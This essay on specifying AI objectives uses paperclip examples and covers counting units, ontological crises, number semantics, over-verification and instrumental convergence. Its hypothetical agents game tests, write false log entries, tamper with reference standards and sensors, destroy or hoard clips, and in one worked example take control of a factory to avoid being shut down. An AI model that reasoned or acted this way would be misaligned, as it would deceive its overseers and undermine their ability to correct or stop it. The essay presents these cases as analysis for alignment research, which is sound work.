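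A customer who orders a poster in two colours would not accept one printed only in navy on the grounds that navy and blue are both colours. The writer of an objective has to specify that overlapping items like these count once, because a program that lists everything the noun can apply to will count them separately.

The designer also has to decide how to count unfinished units. *Partialhood* (Liebesman, 2022) distinguishes a part of a thing from a partial thing. A bedroom window is part of a house but not a partial house, while a half-built house is a partial house but not yet part of any house. Only partial things affect a count, so two oranges and a few loose seeds are still exactly two oranges. If a deadline arrives when an agent has finished 600 clips and half-bent another 400, the 400 are partial clips. The total is 600 if the designer excludes them and 800 if each counts as half.

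### Tiny clips and one large lump

A factory seldom has trouble with flecks of rust, but the size of the unit can change what an agent makes. Suppose the agent has its kilogram of wire and earns 1 cent per clip. Bending a clip costs 0.2 cents in machine time, whatever its size, and cutting is free. Ordinary clips weigh 1 g, so the agent's profit is

1,000 × (1 − 0.2) = 800 cents, or $8.

If it makes clips of 0.01 g instead, the profit is

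100,000 × (1 − 0.2) = 80,000 cents, or $800.

With the usual proportions, each of these clips would be about a fifth as long as an ordinary one, and its wire would be about a fifth as thick. It would have the shape of a clip but be of little use in an office.

Paying by weight removes this incentive. At 1 cent per gram of finished steel, the tiny clips bring in $10 and cost $200 to bend. The 1,000 ordinary clips still earn $8 after the cost of bending, but a single lump of steel needs no bending and earns $10, so the agent makes the lump.

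The designer could then pay 1 cent for each separate object that weighs between 0.8 and 1.2 g. Neither the tiny clips nor the lump would earn anything. The object in this range that takes the least material and work is a straight piece of wire weighing 0.8 g. The agent can cut 1,250 of them and earn $12.50.

| Payment | Most profitable product | Profit | Clause that blocks it | What the clause leaves open |
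|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per clip | 100,000 clips of 0.01 g | $800 | Pay by weight | How many objects the steel makes |
| 1 cent per gram | One lump of 1 kg | $10 | Pay per object of 0.8 to 1.2 g | The object's shape |
| 1 cent per object of 0.8 to 1.2 g | 1,250 straight pieces | $12.50 | Require the bends of a paperclip | Whether it holds paper |
| 1 cent per bent clip of 0.8 to 1.2 g | 1,250 clips of 0.8 g | $10 | Require it to hold ten sheets | How long and how often it must hold them |

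The clips in the last row may be perfectly good. A designer can stop adding clauses once the cheapest product that satisfies them is one the customer would accept, even if the definition of a paperclip is still incomplete. The customer might want another clause about repeated use to rule out Petersen's clips that snap after one use.

### When the agent's model of the world changes

These clauses refer to weights, bends and pieces of wire, so the agent's ontology, its model of the states and objects in its environment, must include them. An agent that learns may replace its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens to an objective defined in the old model. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If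 it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the objective no longer determines which states are good.

De Blanc proposes translating the objective. For each state s in the new model, a map φ (phi) gives a probability to every state t in the old one. The new utility of s is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) × U_old(t)

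where the sum runs over all the old states t. To find φ, he also uses a second map from the old model to the new one. The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. A program can start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same must hold in the opposite direction, and the models should make similar predictions about the agent's sensors. De Blanc adds up the mismatches with a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and a search program adjusts both maps to make the total small.

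He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It scores 1 for standing at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that there are five places. The best map from ten runs of the search was roughly this:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | New utility |
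|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. A goal in the middle of the corridor would translate less neatly. If the agent had originally scored 1 for standing in the second place, the same map would give it 1 for the second place and 0.503 for the third, so the new objective would reward a place that nobody intended to reward.

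De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point. It applies only to models with a finite list of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. It matches states by how they behave and what the sensors detect, so it could treat a cracked paperclip as a sound one if the sensors miss the crack.

### The diamond maximizer

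*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses a product that is easier to define precisely than paperclips. It asks for a program that would make about as much diamond as is physically possible if run on an impossibly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility function adds up the time all these atoms spend bonded this way. Although the problem leaves out the complexity of human values, Yudkowsky considers it unsolved and extremely difficult.

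Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines one attempt. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, and they build an agent that considers only universes of indivisible atoms. Its model labels every carbon atom "6" and lists the atoms bound to it. The utility function can then count the atoms of type 6 that have exactly four neighbours of type 6. This would work if the universe really consisted of indivisible atoms.

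In the actual universe, the agent would encounter the results of quantum experiments. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep pursuing diamonds. The agent can't do this, because none of the universes it considers contains a nucleus. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer built from indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the images from its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the supposed simulation. It is unclear what the agent would do, but it would give no value to real diamonds, because they have no indivisible carbon atoms.

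Adding nuclear physics to the agent's models would fix this failure, but physicists may yet find that quarks are made of something smaller. A general solution needs a rule for redefining the old terms in any new model. Arbital calls this redefinition utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. De Blanc's map does something similar for very small models.

Rebinding can also require a decision about what is valuable. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition has a clause that includes it, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that clause. The agent can learn from physics how carbon-14 differs from other carbon, but not whether the customer would accept a diamond made from it.

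A real agent would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would use different models for different purposes, such as a model that represents wings for designing aircraft and one that represents atoms for chemistry. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and a program that searched the model for atoms of type 6 would then no longer find the diamonds.

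### Units defined by a test

A shop could define a paperclip as anything that passes a test, rather than by its parts. A machine weighs the object and checks that it can hold ten sheets of paper for a minute. The result does not depend on which theory of matter the agent believes. De Blanc acknowledges that a goal defined by the possible inputs to an agent's sensors needs no translation when the agent's model changes, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, has this kind of goal. It maximizes the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

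De Blanc rejects the approach because the people who build agents want changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces it. In Arbital's example, an agent that wants its camera to show diamonds could build a machine that takes over the camera and shows it pictures of diamonds.

The paperclip test is much easier to cheat. If the score is the number of passes in the log, the agent can send one good clip through the machine 1,000 times. A serial number on each clip would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a program from writing false passes into the log. Even if the log is accurate, the agent can exploit rounding. If the scale rounds to the nearest 0.1 g, a clip of 0.76 g passes as 0.8 g, and the agent can make 1,315 clips from its kilogram instead of 1,250.

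A physical standard has a similar weakness. Suppose the order defines a kilogram as the weight of a brass block in the shop. An agent that attaches 100 g of lead to the block can use 1.1 kg of wire without breaking its limit. The order can prevent this by specifying the block's weight on the day the customer signed. Similarly, Arbital suggests that the diamond maximizer should treat the boundaries of "diamond" as a fact about the past, so that nothing it does later can change them.

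The designer could also score the number of objects that would pass if somebody tested them honestly on an unaltered machine, so that tampering would no longer help. But the agent would then have to identify objects, people and an unaltered machine in its model, which is the translation problem again. Asking the programmers about doubtful cases, as Arbital recommends, has the same difficulty, because a new model may make it unclear what a programmer is.

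Unsigned comments under the Arbital entry argue that this problem comes largely from the toy example, in which people are tempted to write a definition of diamond directly into a fixed model. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same process to work it out again under a new theory of physics. This is a good reply to the story about indivisible atoms, but it does not show how to make the agent pursue diamonds instead of the sensor readings it learned from. The comments concede that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

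For a simple bending machine that cannot reach the test equipment or the log, a test is probably good enough. A more flexible agent can exploit a weak test without touching the equipment, as the language models did when they invented summaries that a format checker accepted. The customer can also open a few boxes at random and try the clips on real paper. This would reveal missing or flimsy clips, provided the agent cannot predict which boxes the customer will open.

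## Exactly, at least, at most: what a number in an instruction requires

An order for 1,000 paperclips could mean "exactly 1,000" or "at least 1,000", and 1,003 paperclips would fill it only in the second sense. Linguists have argued since the 1970s about how much of the intended sense comes from the meaning of number words and how much listeners add from the context.

In *The Number of Meanings of English Number Words*, Kennedy (2010) illustrates the problem with three sentences. "Kim has three children" normally means exactly three, "Kim needs to get three As" means at least three, and "Kim may enroll in three courses" means at most three.

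### Whether "three" means at least three

For many years, the standard theory was Laurence Horn's 1972 proposal that a sentence such as "Kim has three children" literally claims only that Kim has at least three. Listeners often infer "and no more than three" from what else the speaker could have said. If Kim had four children, a helpful speaker who knew that would have said "four", which is just as easy to say and more informative, so the listener concludes that Kim does not have four. Linguists call this kind of conclusion an implicature, and the context can cancel it.

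Some everyday sentences support Horn. Kennedy (2015), in *A “de-Fregean” semantics (and neo-Gricean pragmatics) for modified and unmodified numerals*, notes that "Kim took three classes, if not four" sounds fine, although it should sound strange if "three" always excluded four. A rule that nobody who misses three questions will get a driving licence also fails a candidate who misses four. Snyder discusses the remark that John "only has three" children. If "three" ruled out four children by itself, "only" would have nothing left to exclude.

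The evidence on the other side includes sentences in which implicatures normally disappear. Kennedy imagines a country with three groups of taxpayers. The law allows group A no exemptions, group B up to two and group C up to four, and everyone claims as many as the law allows. A speaker can truthfully say, "No individual who was allowed to claim two exemptions claimed four." Listeners can understand "two" as a maximum here, so the sentence concerns only group B. If "some" replaces "two", the sentence becomes false, because the law also allows group C some exemptions and its members claim four. Horn's theory explains the upper limits of both words in the same way, so it wrongly predicts that they will behave alike. Kennedy concludes that the upper limit can be part of the number word's meaning.

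The theories differ in what they take "Kim took three classes" to claim. Let P be the set of classes and Q the set of things Kim took, so that |P ∩ Q| is the number of classes she took. On Horn's theory, the literal claim is

|P ∩ Q| ≥ 3

and on a theory that Richard Breheny defended in 2008, it is

|P ∩ Q| = 3

Kennedy also gets an exact meaning, but by a different route:

max{n : Kim took at least n classes} = 3

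If Kim took four classes, she took at least one, two, three and four. The highest of these numbers is 4, so "Kim took three classes" is false on the exact meaning. To explain "three classes, if not four", Kennedy derives a simpler meaning from the exact one, in which "three" just names the number 3. The sentence is then true as long as Kim took some group of three classes, even if she took four. In his view, the exact meaning is the default and the "at least" meaning appears only in special contexts.

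The dispute matters less to someone writing an objective than to linguists. *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* (Katzir and Ariel, 2026) points out that the rival theories agree that listeners take the number in an ordinary statement to be exact before they consider the particular context. But "Make 1,000 paperclips" is an order, and it works more like a sentence about what somebody has to do.

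### Floors from "must" and ceilings from "may"

Words of requirement, such as "must", typically make a number a minimum, while words of permission, such as "may", make it a maximum. Kennedy's examples of requirements include "You must provide three letters of recommendation" and "Mary needs three As to get into Oxford". An applicant with four letters has met the requirement, and so has Mary if she gets four As. His examples of permission include "You may have half the cake" and "You are permitted to take three cards". A player who takes four cards has broken the rule.

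Kennedy explains this by the order in which the meanings of the words combine. Suppose a college's rules permit Kim to take three, four or five classes. A sentence such as "Kim is required to take three classes" can then mean

max{n : in every permitted plan, Kim takes at least n classes} = 3

Kim takes at least three classes in every permitted plan, but four or more in only some. The highest number that every plan reaches is therefore 3, and the sentence is true even though she may take five.

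For "Kim is allowed to take three classes", the word "every" becomes "some":

max{n : in some permitted plan, Kim takes at least n classes} = 3

This is true if the rules permit anything from no classes to three, and false if they permit four.

The parts can also combine in the opposite order. The first sentence then means that Kim takes exactly three classes in every permitted plan, as she might under a fixed timetable. The second means only that some permitted plan has exactly three classes, which leaves open whether she may take four. Kennedy calls this the weak reading. He objects that Breheny's theory gives "allowed" only this reading and has to add the ceiling as an implicature, whereas the ceiling remains in the tax example, where implicatures disappear.

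An agent that books a job candidate's interview might receive the instructions "you need three references" and "you may spend $50". If r is the number of references and s is the spending in dollars, the usual reading is

r ≥ 3 and s ≤ 50

The agent can collect five references and spend nothing. On the weak reading, "may" only means that spending $50 is acceptable, so spending $60 would break no rule. People who set budgets rarely mean this, so a programmer should write the ceiling into the objective and will also have to define which payments count against it.

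"Make 1,000 paperclips" contains neither "must" nor "may". It tells the agent what it has to do, so "at least 1,000" is a natural reading, but "exactly 1,000" is also possible. The right reading often depends on the purpose of the instruction. A host with eight chairs who asks an assistant to invite eight guests does not want nine, but a charity that asks for 1,000 signatures would be happy with 1,200.

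Adding "at least" or "at most" usually makes clear whether a number is a minimum or a maximum, but in statements these phrases can also suggest that the speaker doesn't know the exact number. In Kennedy's example, a flight attendant who announces that the aeroplane has at least six emergency exits would alarm passengers, because the attendant seems not to know how many there are. "More than six" would not worry them in the same way. The suggestion of ignorance can disappear in a rule. An official who knows the exact requirement can still say, "You are required to register for at least three classes."

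"Required" and "at most" are less reliable together. "You are required to register for at most three classes" can forbid a fourth class. It can also mean that the student must take some number of classes up to three, that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, and that a fourth may be allowed. "This job needs at most 1 kg of wire" is ambiguous in a similar way, because it could set a limit or estimate how much wire the job will take. An engineer who wants to set a limit can write "The agent may use at most 1 kg of wire" instead.

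### Round numbers and slack

People also use numbers loosely. Cummins (2019) notes in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings* that "100 people attended" can pass as true when 98 or 102 people came. According to *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, a speaker who knows that exactly 489 people were at a rally can say without blame that there were five hundred.

Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, argues that if Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is literally false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. He calls the permitted deviation pragmatic slack. On his theory, the context surrounds the meaning of "three o'clock" with a halo of other times that differ from it only in ways that nobody in the conversation cares about. The word "exactly" shrinks the halo without changing the literal meaning. Lasersohn calls words that do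 this slack regulators.

One difficulty for his theory is an example from *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*: "Lena arrived at 9 o'clock, but she did not arrive at 9 o'clock exactly." The sentence sounds acceptable, but it should sound like a contradiction if both halves are about the same instant and differ only in slack.

How much slack there is depends on the purpose. In Lasersohn's example of a sleep experiment that can start only when all the subjects are asleep, "the subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions. Attackers waiting outside a town can accept "the townspeople are asleep" if a few people with insomnia are awake at home, but not if the same number are standing guard. The number of exceptions is therefore not enough to set a tolerance, because it can also matter which people or items are the exceptions. An office that orders 1,000 paperclips for general use will not notice if two are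 missing, but a hotel that orders one key for each of its 1,000 rooms will be unable to open two rooms if two keys are missing.

Round numbers allow more slack than other numbers. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* mentions a road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it comically precise, but nobody would remark on a sign that said 100 metres. Similarly, a customer who orders 1,000 clips may accept 998, but one who orders 1,003 seems to have a reason for the last three and would not expect to receive 1,000.

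Krifka explains the difference by the effort of speaking. Someone who wants anywhere from 995 to 1,005 clips could name any number in that range, but would choose "a thousand" because it is the shortest to say. A listener who hears "one thousand and three" can infer that the speaker means exactly that number, since a rough figure would have been easier to say.

"A thousand" can be exact or approximate, and Krifka uses probability to choose between the two readings. In his example, someone reports a whole number between 1 and 100, each equally likely in advance. If "forty" is exact, its probability is 1%. If it is approximate, it covers values from about 36 to 44, and he gives a probability of 8%. The approximate reading is therefore the safer guess unless the context calls for precision.

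The length of a number's wording only partly explains how approximate it sounds. Krifka observes that "forty-five minutes" sounds more approximate than "forty minutes", and "twenty-four hours" more approximate than "twenty-three hours". People use three quarters of an hour and a day for rough times because they are familiar units, even when the words are no shorter. The number can also indicate how wide the tolerance is. Krifka says that giving the distance from Amsterdam to Vienna as one thousand kilometres sets the precision at plus or minus 50 km.

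Katzir and Ariel tested whether listeners hear round numbers as approximate. They showed 420 American English speakers a remark, such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", and then the true number. When the remark was off by three, participants were more likely to call it a reasonable description if it used a round number like 30 rather than a number like 32. Participants therefore recognized that speakers may round.

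In two further experiments, with 236 and 234 participants, Katzir and Ariel asked what the speaker had actually said. Participants accepted or rejected a paraphrase with a range, such as "27–33 marbles", or one with "close to 30". The results, with round and other numbers taken together, were as follows:

| Speaker's wording | Accepted the range | Accepted "close to" |
|---|---|---|
| "about 30" | 86% | 87% |
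| "30" | 10% | 37% |
| "exactly 30" | 6% | 21% |

Nearly everyone accepted the plain number as a paraphrase of itself. Participants were no more likely to read round numbers as approximate than other numbers, except for a small difference in the first of these two experiments that did not recur in the second. These results are strong evidence against Krifka's account of what listeners do by default. They fit better with Lasersohn's claim that the literal meaning is exact and that people forgive small errors, although Katzir and Ariel group Lasersohn with Krifka.

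The experiments used statements about marbles and books, not instructions, and deliberately gave no reason why the number mattered. Katzir and Ariel accept that a reason could change how much imprecision people tolerate. They also cite findings that speakers often round numbers. People asked for the time at 6:13 often say 6:15, and participants who knew the exact time of a car accident rounded it more often for a neighbour than for the police. A person who types "1,000" into an instruction may therefore have rounded up from 970, while the agent treats the number as exact.

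Some tolerances apply in only one direction. In Krifka's example, a car is on sale for one thousand euros. The seller would not be satisfied with less, even if the buyer explained that round numbers are approximate, but would hardly refuse more. Resource limits need the opposite tolerance, which allows less but not more. If an agent treats "at most 1 kg of wire" as 1 kg give or take 5%, and extra wire helps it make more clips, it will use 1,050 g every time.

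### What the number covers

Even an exact number leaves open what it applies to, such as a single day or a whole job. Kennedy's examples include a student who has to take "three classes per quarter" and a woman who can have 2,000 calories "a day" without putting on weight. Removing the time phrase changes the rule. The student has to take nine classes over three quarters, but taking all nine in the autumn would break the rule. Similarly, an agent that may spend $50 a day can spend $1,500 on a 30-day job, but only $50 if the limit covers the whole job.

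The verb often determines whether existing items count. An agent told to "make 1,000 paperclips" should supply new ones, whereas one told to "have 1,000 paperclips ready" can use those already in the cupboard. It also matters whether the agent has to make the clips itself. A craft teacher who tells a pupil to make ten clips wants the pupil to bend the wire, but an office manager is usually happy with clips from any supplier.

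Whoever writes the instruction also has to specify how long the result should last. A petition needs 1,000 signatures on the day the organizer hands it in, but it doesn't have to be preserved indefinitely. A hospital that keeps 1,000 masks in reserve wants to have at least that many even as staff use them. Most orders for goods fall between these cases, since the goods have to last at least until the customer collects them.

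When an instruction goes to several machines, the number can apply to each machine or to all of them together. If five machines have to make 1,000 clips, the total could be 1,000 or 5,000. If they may use 1 kg of wire, the total could be 1 kg or 5 kg. An engineer who copies one machine's instructions to four more can therefore multiply both the total target and the total limit by five.

### Ten utility functions for one order

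An instruction can require "exactly", "at least", "at most" or "about" a given number. Its scope involves five more choices, each with two options: in total or per day, existing or new, by the agent or by anyone, at one moment or permanently, and each or together. This gives 4 × 2⁵ = 128 combinations, though some make little sense.

The table gives a utility function for ten of the main readings. Each function gives 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent controls five machines and has a deadline T at the end of a five-day week. The symbols are:

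- m is the number of good clips that the agent makes after receiving the order and that still exist at the deadline.
- m_d is the number of good clips it makes on day d, and m_i is the number it makes with machine i.
- N(t) is the number of good clips in the shop at time t, whoever made them and whenever they did so.

In the columns for 999 to 5,000 clips, the shop starts empty, the agent spreads the work as evenly as possible over the days and machines, and the finished clips stay in the shop. In the last column, the shop starts with 1,000 clips and the agent makes none.

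| Reading | Condition for U = 1 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 5,000 | 1,000 already there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 new clips | m ≥ 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1,000 new clips | m = 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 1,000 new clips | m ≤ 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| About 1,000 new clips | 980 ≤ m ≤ 1,020 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 1,000 in the shop at the deadline | N(T) ≥ 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
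| Exactly 1,000 in the shop at the deadline | N(T) = 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At least 1,000 in the shop at some moment | N(t) ≥ 1,000 for some t ≤ T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| There are always 1,000 in the shop | N(t) ≥ 1,000 for every t ≥ T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 new clips every day | m_d ≥ 1,000 on all five days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 new clips from each machine | m_i ≥ 1,000 for all five machines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

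Only the result with 1,000 new clips satisfies the first eight readings, but it fails the last two. Each function also rewards something the customer is unlikely to want.

If the objective is "at least 1,000 new clips", an agent in a shop with 1,000 old clips can score 1 by straightening them all and bending them again, which leaves the customer with the same clips they started with.

An instruction to make "exactly 1,000 new clips" rewards an agent for destroying good clips. Suppose one clip in 100 comes out faulty and the agent doesn't sort the good clips from the faulty ones. A batch of 1,030 will almost certainly contain at least 1,000 good clips. But the chance of getting exactly 1,000 is only one in eight, even with the best batch size, which is about 1,010. The agent can do much better by making a larger batch, sorting it and scrapping every good clip after the thousandth.

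An agent told to make "at most 1,000" items can satisfy the instruction by making none. "About 1,000" requires it to make some, but if the agent also has to pay for wire, it will stop at the lowest number the customer accepts, say 980, even when the customer chose the range only to allow for accidents.

If the instruction is read as a requirement on the number of clips in the shop, it doesn't matter where the clips came from. An agent that needs at least 1,000 by the deadline can take them from the shop next door. If it needs exactly 1,000 and a colleague has made five more, it has an incentive to destroy five clips or lock the colleague out.

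If the objective says "at some moment", the agent can make clips from wire so brittle that they snap an hour after the count. If it says "there are always 1,000", the score falls to 0 as soon as the customer takes the order home, so the agent does best by locking the storeroom and guarding the stock forever, perhaps with a large reserve in case some clips rust.

An agent with a daily target that could finish 1,500 clips on Monday gains by leaving 500 of them one bend short and completing them on Tuesday, so that they count toward Tuesday's target. If each machine has its own target, the agent gains by running a worn-out machine that spoils half its wire, even after the other four have made more than enough clips.

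All ten functions are all-or-nothing, so a customer who would rather have 999 clips than none needs a different one. The function U = min(m, 1,000)/1,000 gives 0.999 for 999 new clips and 1 for 1,000 or more. An agent with this objective loses little by stopping slightly short, so it may leave out the last few clips if they are expensive to make.

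## Why a finite target does not limit an agent's effort

An objective that gives 1 for at least 1,000 clips and 0 for fewer has a highest possible score, but an agent could still have a reason to continue once the clips are in the box. Bostrom argued this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an extremely capable machine whose only goal is to make one million paperclips. After the machine has apparently made them, there is still a tiny chance that it miscounted, that its memories are false or that it hallucinated the whole production run. Checking again therefore has a slightly higher expected score than stopping, and so does building more computers to do the checking. Spending ever more resources in this way is called over-verification.

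The size of the target makes no difference. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, gives the same argument for a machine that has to make only ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion" because the machine turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for a goal that needed very little.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar point with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, there could be a leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. Extra water earns no points in itself, but it raises the probability that the cauldron counts as full, so a broom with buckets to spare keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

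An agent that has to make "at least" 1,000 clips can add a safety margin by making spares, as the broom does with water, and can also check its work, as Bostrom's machine does. An agent that has to make "exactly" 1,000 can't keep adding spares, but it can still check its work.

Both examples rely on the same five premises:

1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Its score depends on the world, such as how many clips exist, and not on what the agent believes or reports.
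3. It is never completely certain that it has succeeded.
4. It can always use more resources to make success more likely.
5. Using those resources takes nothing away from its score.

If all five are true, the agent never stops, because some further action always has a higher expected score than doing nothing. The agent doesn't need to dislike people or want more than a million paperclips.

### When another recount is worth it

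Suppose an agent has filled its box and is 99% sure that it holds at least 1,000 good clips. Each recount cuts the remaining chance of failure tenfold, because the agent replaces any clips it finds missing. Recounting without replacing them would not improve the agent's expected score, which depends on the number of good clips in the box and not on its confidence.

| Recounts | Probability of success | Gain from the last recount | Expected score if each recount costs 0.0001 |
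|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.9989 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99969 |
| 4 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 | 0.999599 |

The gain from recount number k is 0.09 × 10⁻ᵏ, which is never zero, so with no penalty for recounting, the agent continues forever. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0001, the agent stops after two, because the third would add only 0.00009. Even a penalty of one trillionth would stop it after ten.

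The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that resources are free. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions a related result, Good's theorem: free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer, because the agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. But Tarsney adds that real information is almost never literally free.

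The cost of electricity stops the agent only if it lowers the agent's score. Otherwise, the shop's owner may lose thousands of dollars with no effect on the score. A designer can include the cost in the score as a penalty or limit total spending with a budget.

The agent also has a reason to avoid risky ways of checking. All the recounts together can raise its chance of success by at most 1 percentage point, because the original chance of failure was 1%. It would not accept a 2% risk of destroying the clips to build a perfect counting machine. After two recounts, it would not accept even a 0.02% risk, because only 0.01% is left to gain.

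### Doubt, instruments and other goals

A designer could try to remove the agent's doubt by treating any probability above 99.9% as certainty. The agent would then gain nothing by continuing after the first recount, but it would also lose nothing, since every plan above 99.9% gets the same score. It would need another rule to choose the plan that stops.

Recounting may also stop adding certainty before the agent runs out of resources. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's camera has a fault that makes it see clips that aren't there. Recounts with the same camera can never make the agent more than 99.9% sure, so it has a reason to get a second camera or a scale, or to have a person look in the box. If its own memory could be faulty, it might also have a reason to get a second computer.

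People rarely check a finished job for long, partly because they have other things to do. An agent with 20 orders to fill has the same reason to move on. But if all its goals are finite, it will eventually have finished them all, as far as it can tell, and checking one will no longer delay another. An endless goal, such as making as much money as possible, would keep it busy but bring back the original paperclip problem.

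Scoring the agent on a log entry instead of the clips would remove some of its doubt but bring back the problem of false entries.

### Deadlines and yearly quotas

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational for this agent because either would delay the delivery.

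This is convincing for the trip to the store, but the agent may still find something to do after handing over the milk. There is a small chance that the carton contains cream or that the agent went to the wrong house. If a late delivery scores more than no delivery, the agent can gain by checking for these mistakes, and it no longer has to hurry back with milk.

Adding a deadline seems to solve this. If the agent must deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does afterwards can change whether it succeeded. The same applies to an order for 1,000 clips by 5 p.m. today. The objective must depend on the clips in the box at 5 p.m., because an agent scored on proving its success later would still have a reason to gather evidence. A very cautious maximizer might also allow for its clock being fast, but a designer can deal with that by switching the agent off.

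The agent can still gather resources before the deadline. Suppose it finishes the clips early, and each recount takes half an hour and cuts the chance of failure tenfold. It could also spend three hours building an inspection machine, after which each half-hour inspection would cut that chance a thousandfold.

| Time left | Reduction from recounts alone | Reduction if the agent builds the machine first |
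|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10⁴ | none, because the machine isn't ready |
| 4 hours | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 4½ hours | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 6 hours | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

The agent does better by recounting if it has less than four and a half hours left, and by building the machine first if it has more. This supports the suggestion in *Superintelligence 12* that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive than working directly on the task. But how short the deadline must be to have this effect depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that could build the machine in a minute would do so even with only an hour left.

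Some jobs have no final deadline. A hospital needs masks every year, and a factory may have a yearly quota of exactly 10 million paperclips. Some people argue that a repeated target also prevents over-verification. After thousands of recounts, there is only a tiny chance that this year's total is wrong, while taking over more of the world's resources to check again could provoke people to resist and endanger next year's production. They conclude that the agent does better by leaving people alone and starting on the next batch.

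This argument works if people are a threat only when the agent provokes them. But they might switch it off for other reasons. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that they shut the agent down for good before it meets that year's quota. Over 50 years, it can expect to meet about 39 quotas. Now suppose it could remove this danger immediately by taking control of the factory, with a 10% chance of being shut down in the attempt. It would then expect to meet 0.9 × 50 = 45 quotas, so taking control would be worth the risk.

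A single order with a short deadline is safer than a quota, which makes another recount less attractive but gives the agent 50 years of future production to protect. With a single one-year order, the agent has a 99% chance of success if it leaves people alone and 90% if it tries to take control.

### Do most agents want more resources?

Bostrom expects intelligent agents to gather resources whatever their ultimate goals, because resources are useful for almost any goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. If he is right, designers should expect even an agent with a modest target to seek more resources than its task needs.

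Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one, because he values his time more than the wealth he might gain. Whether an agent should pursue resources depends on what it would have to give up, the risks and its alternatives. Gallow adds that how much these sacrifices matter depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can assume that they are minor just because the agent is intelligent.

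To find out what agents would do in general, Gallow imagines choosing an agent's desires at random. Every possible course of history gets a score, and the scores are independent of each other and have the same average. He proves that, given any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one acquires resources and the other doesn't.

With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one certain outcome, its expected utility is the score of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. If it leads to several possible outcomes, its expected utility is an average, and high and low scores partly cancel out. When the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

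σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if the agent chooses act A. For one certain outcome this is σ. For four equally likely outcomes it is σ × √(4 × 1/16) = σ/2. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

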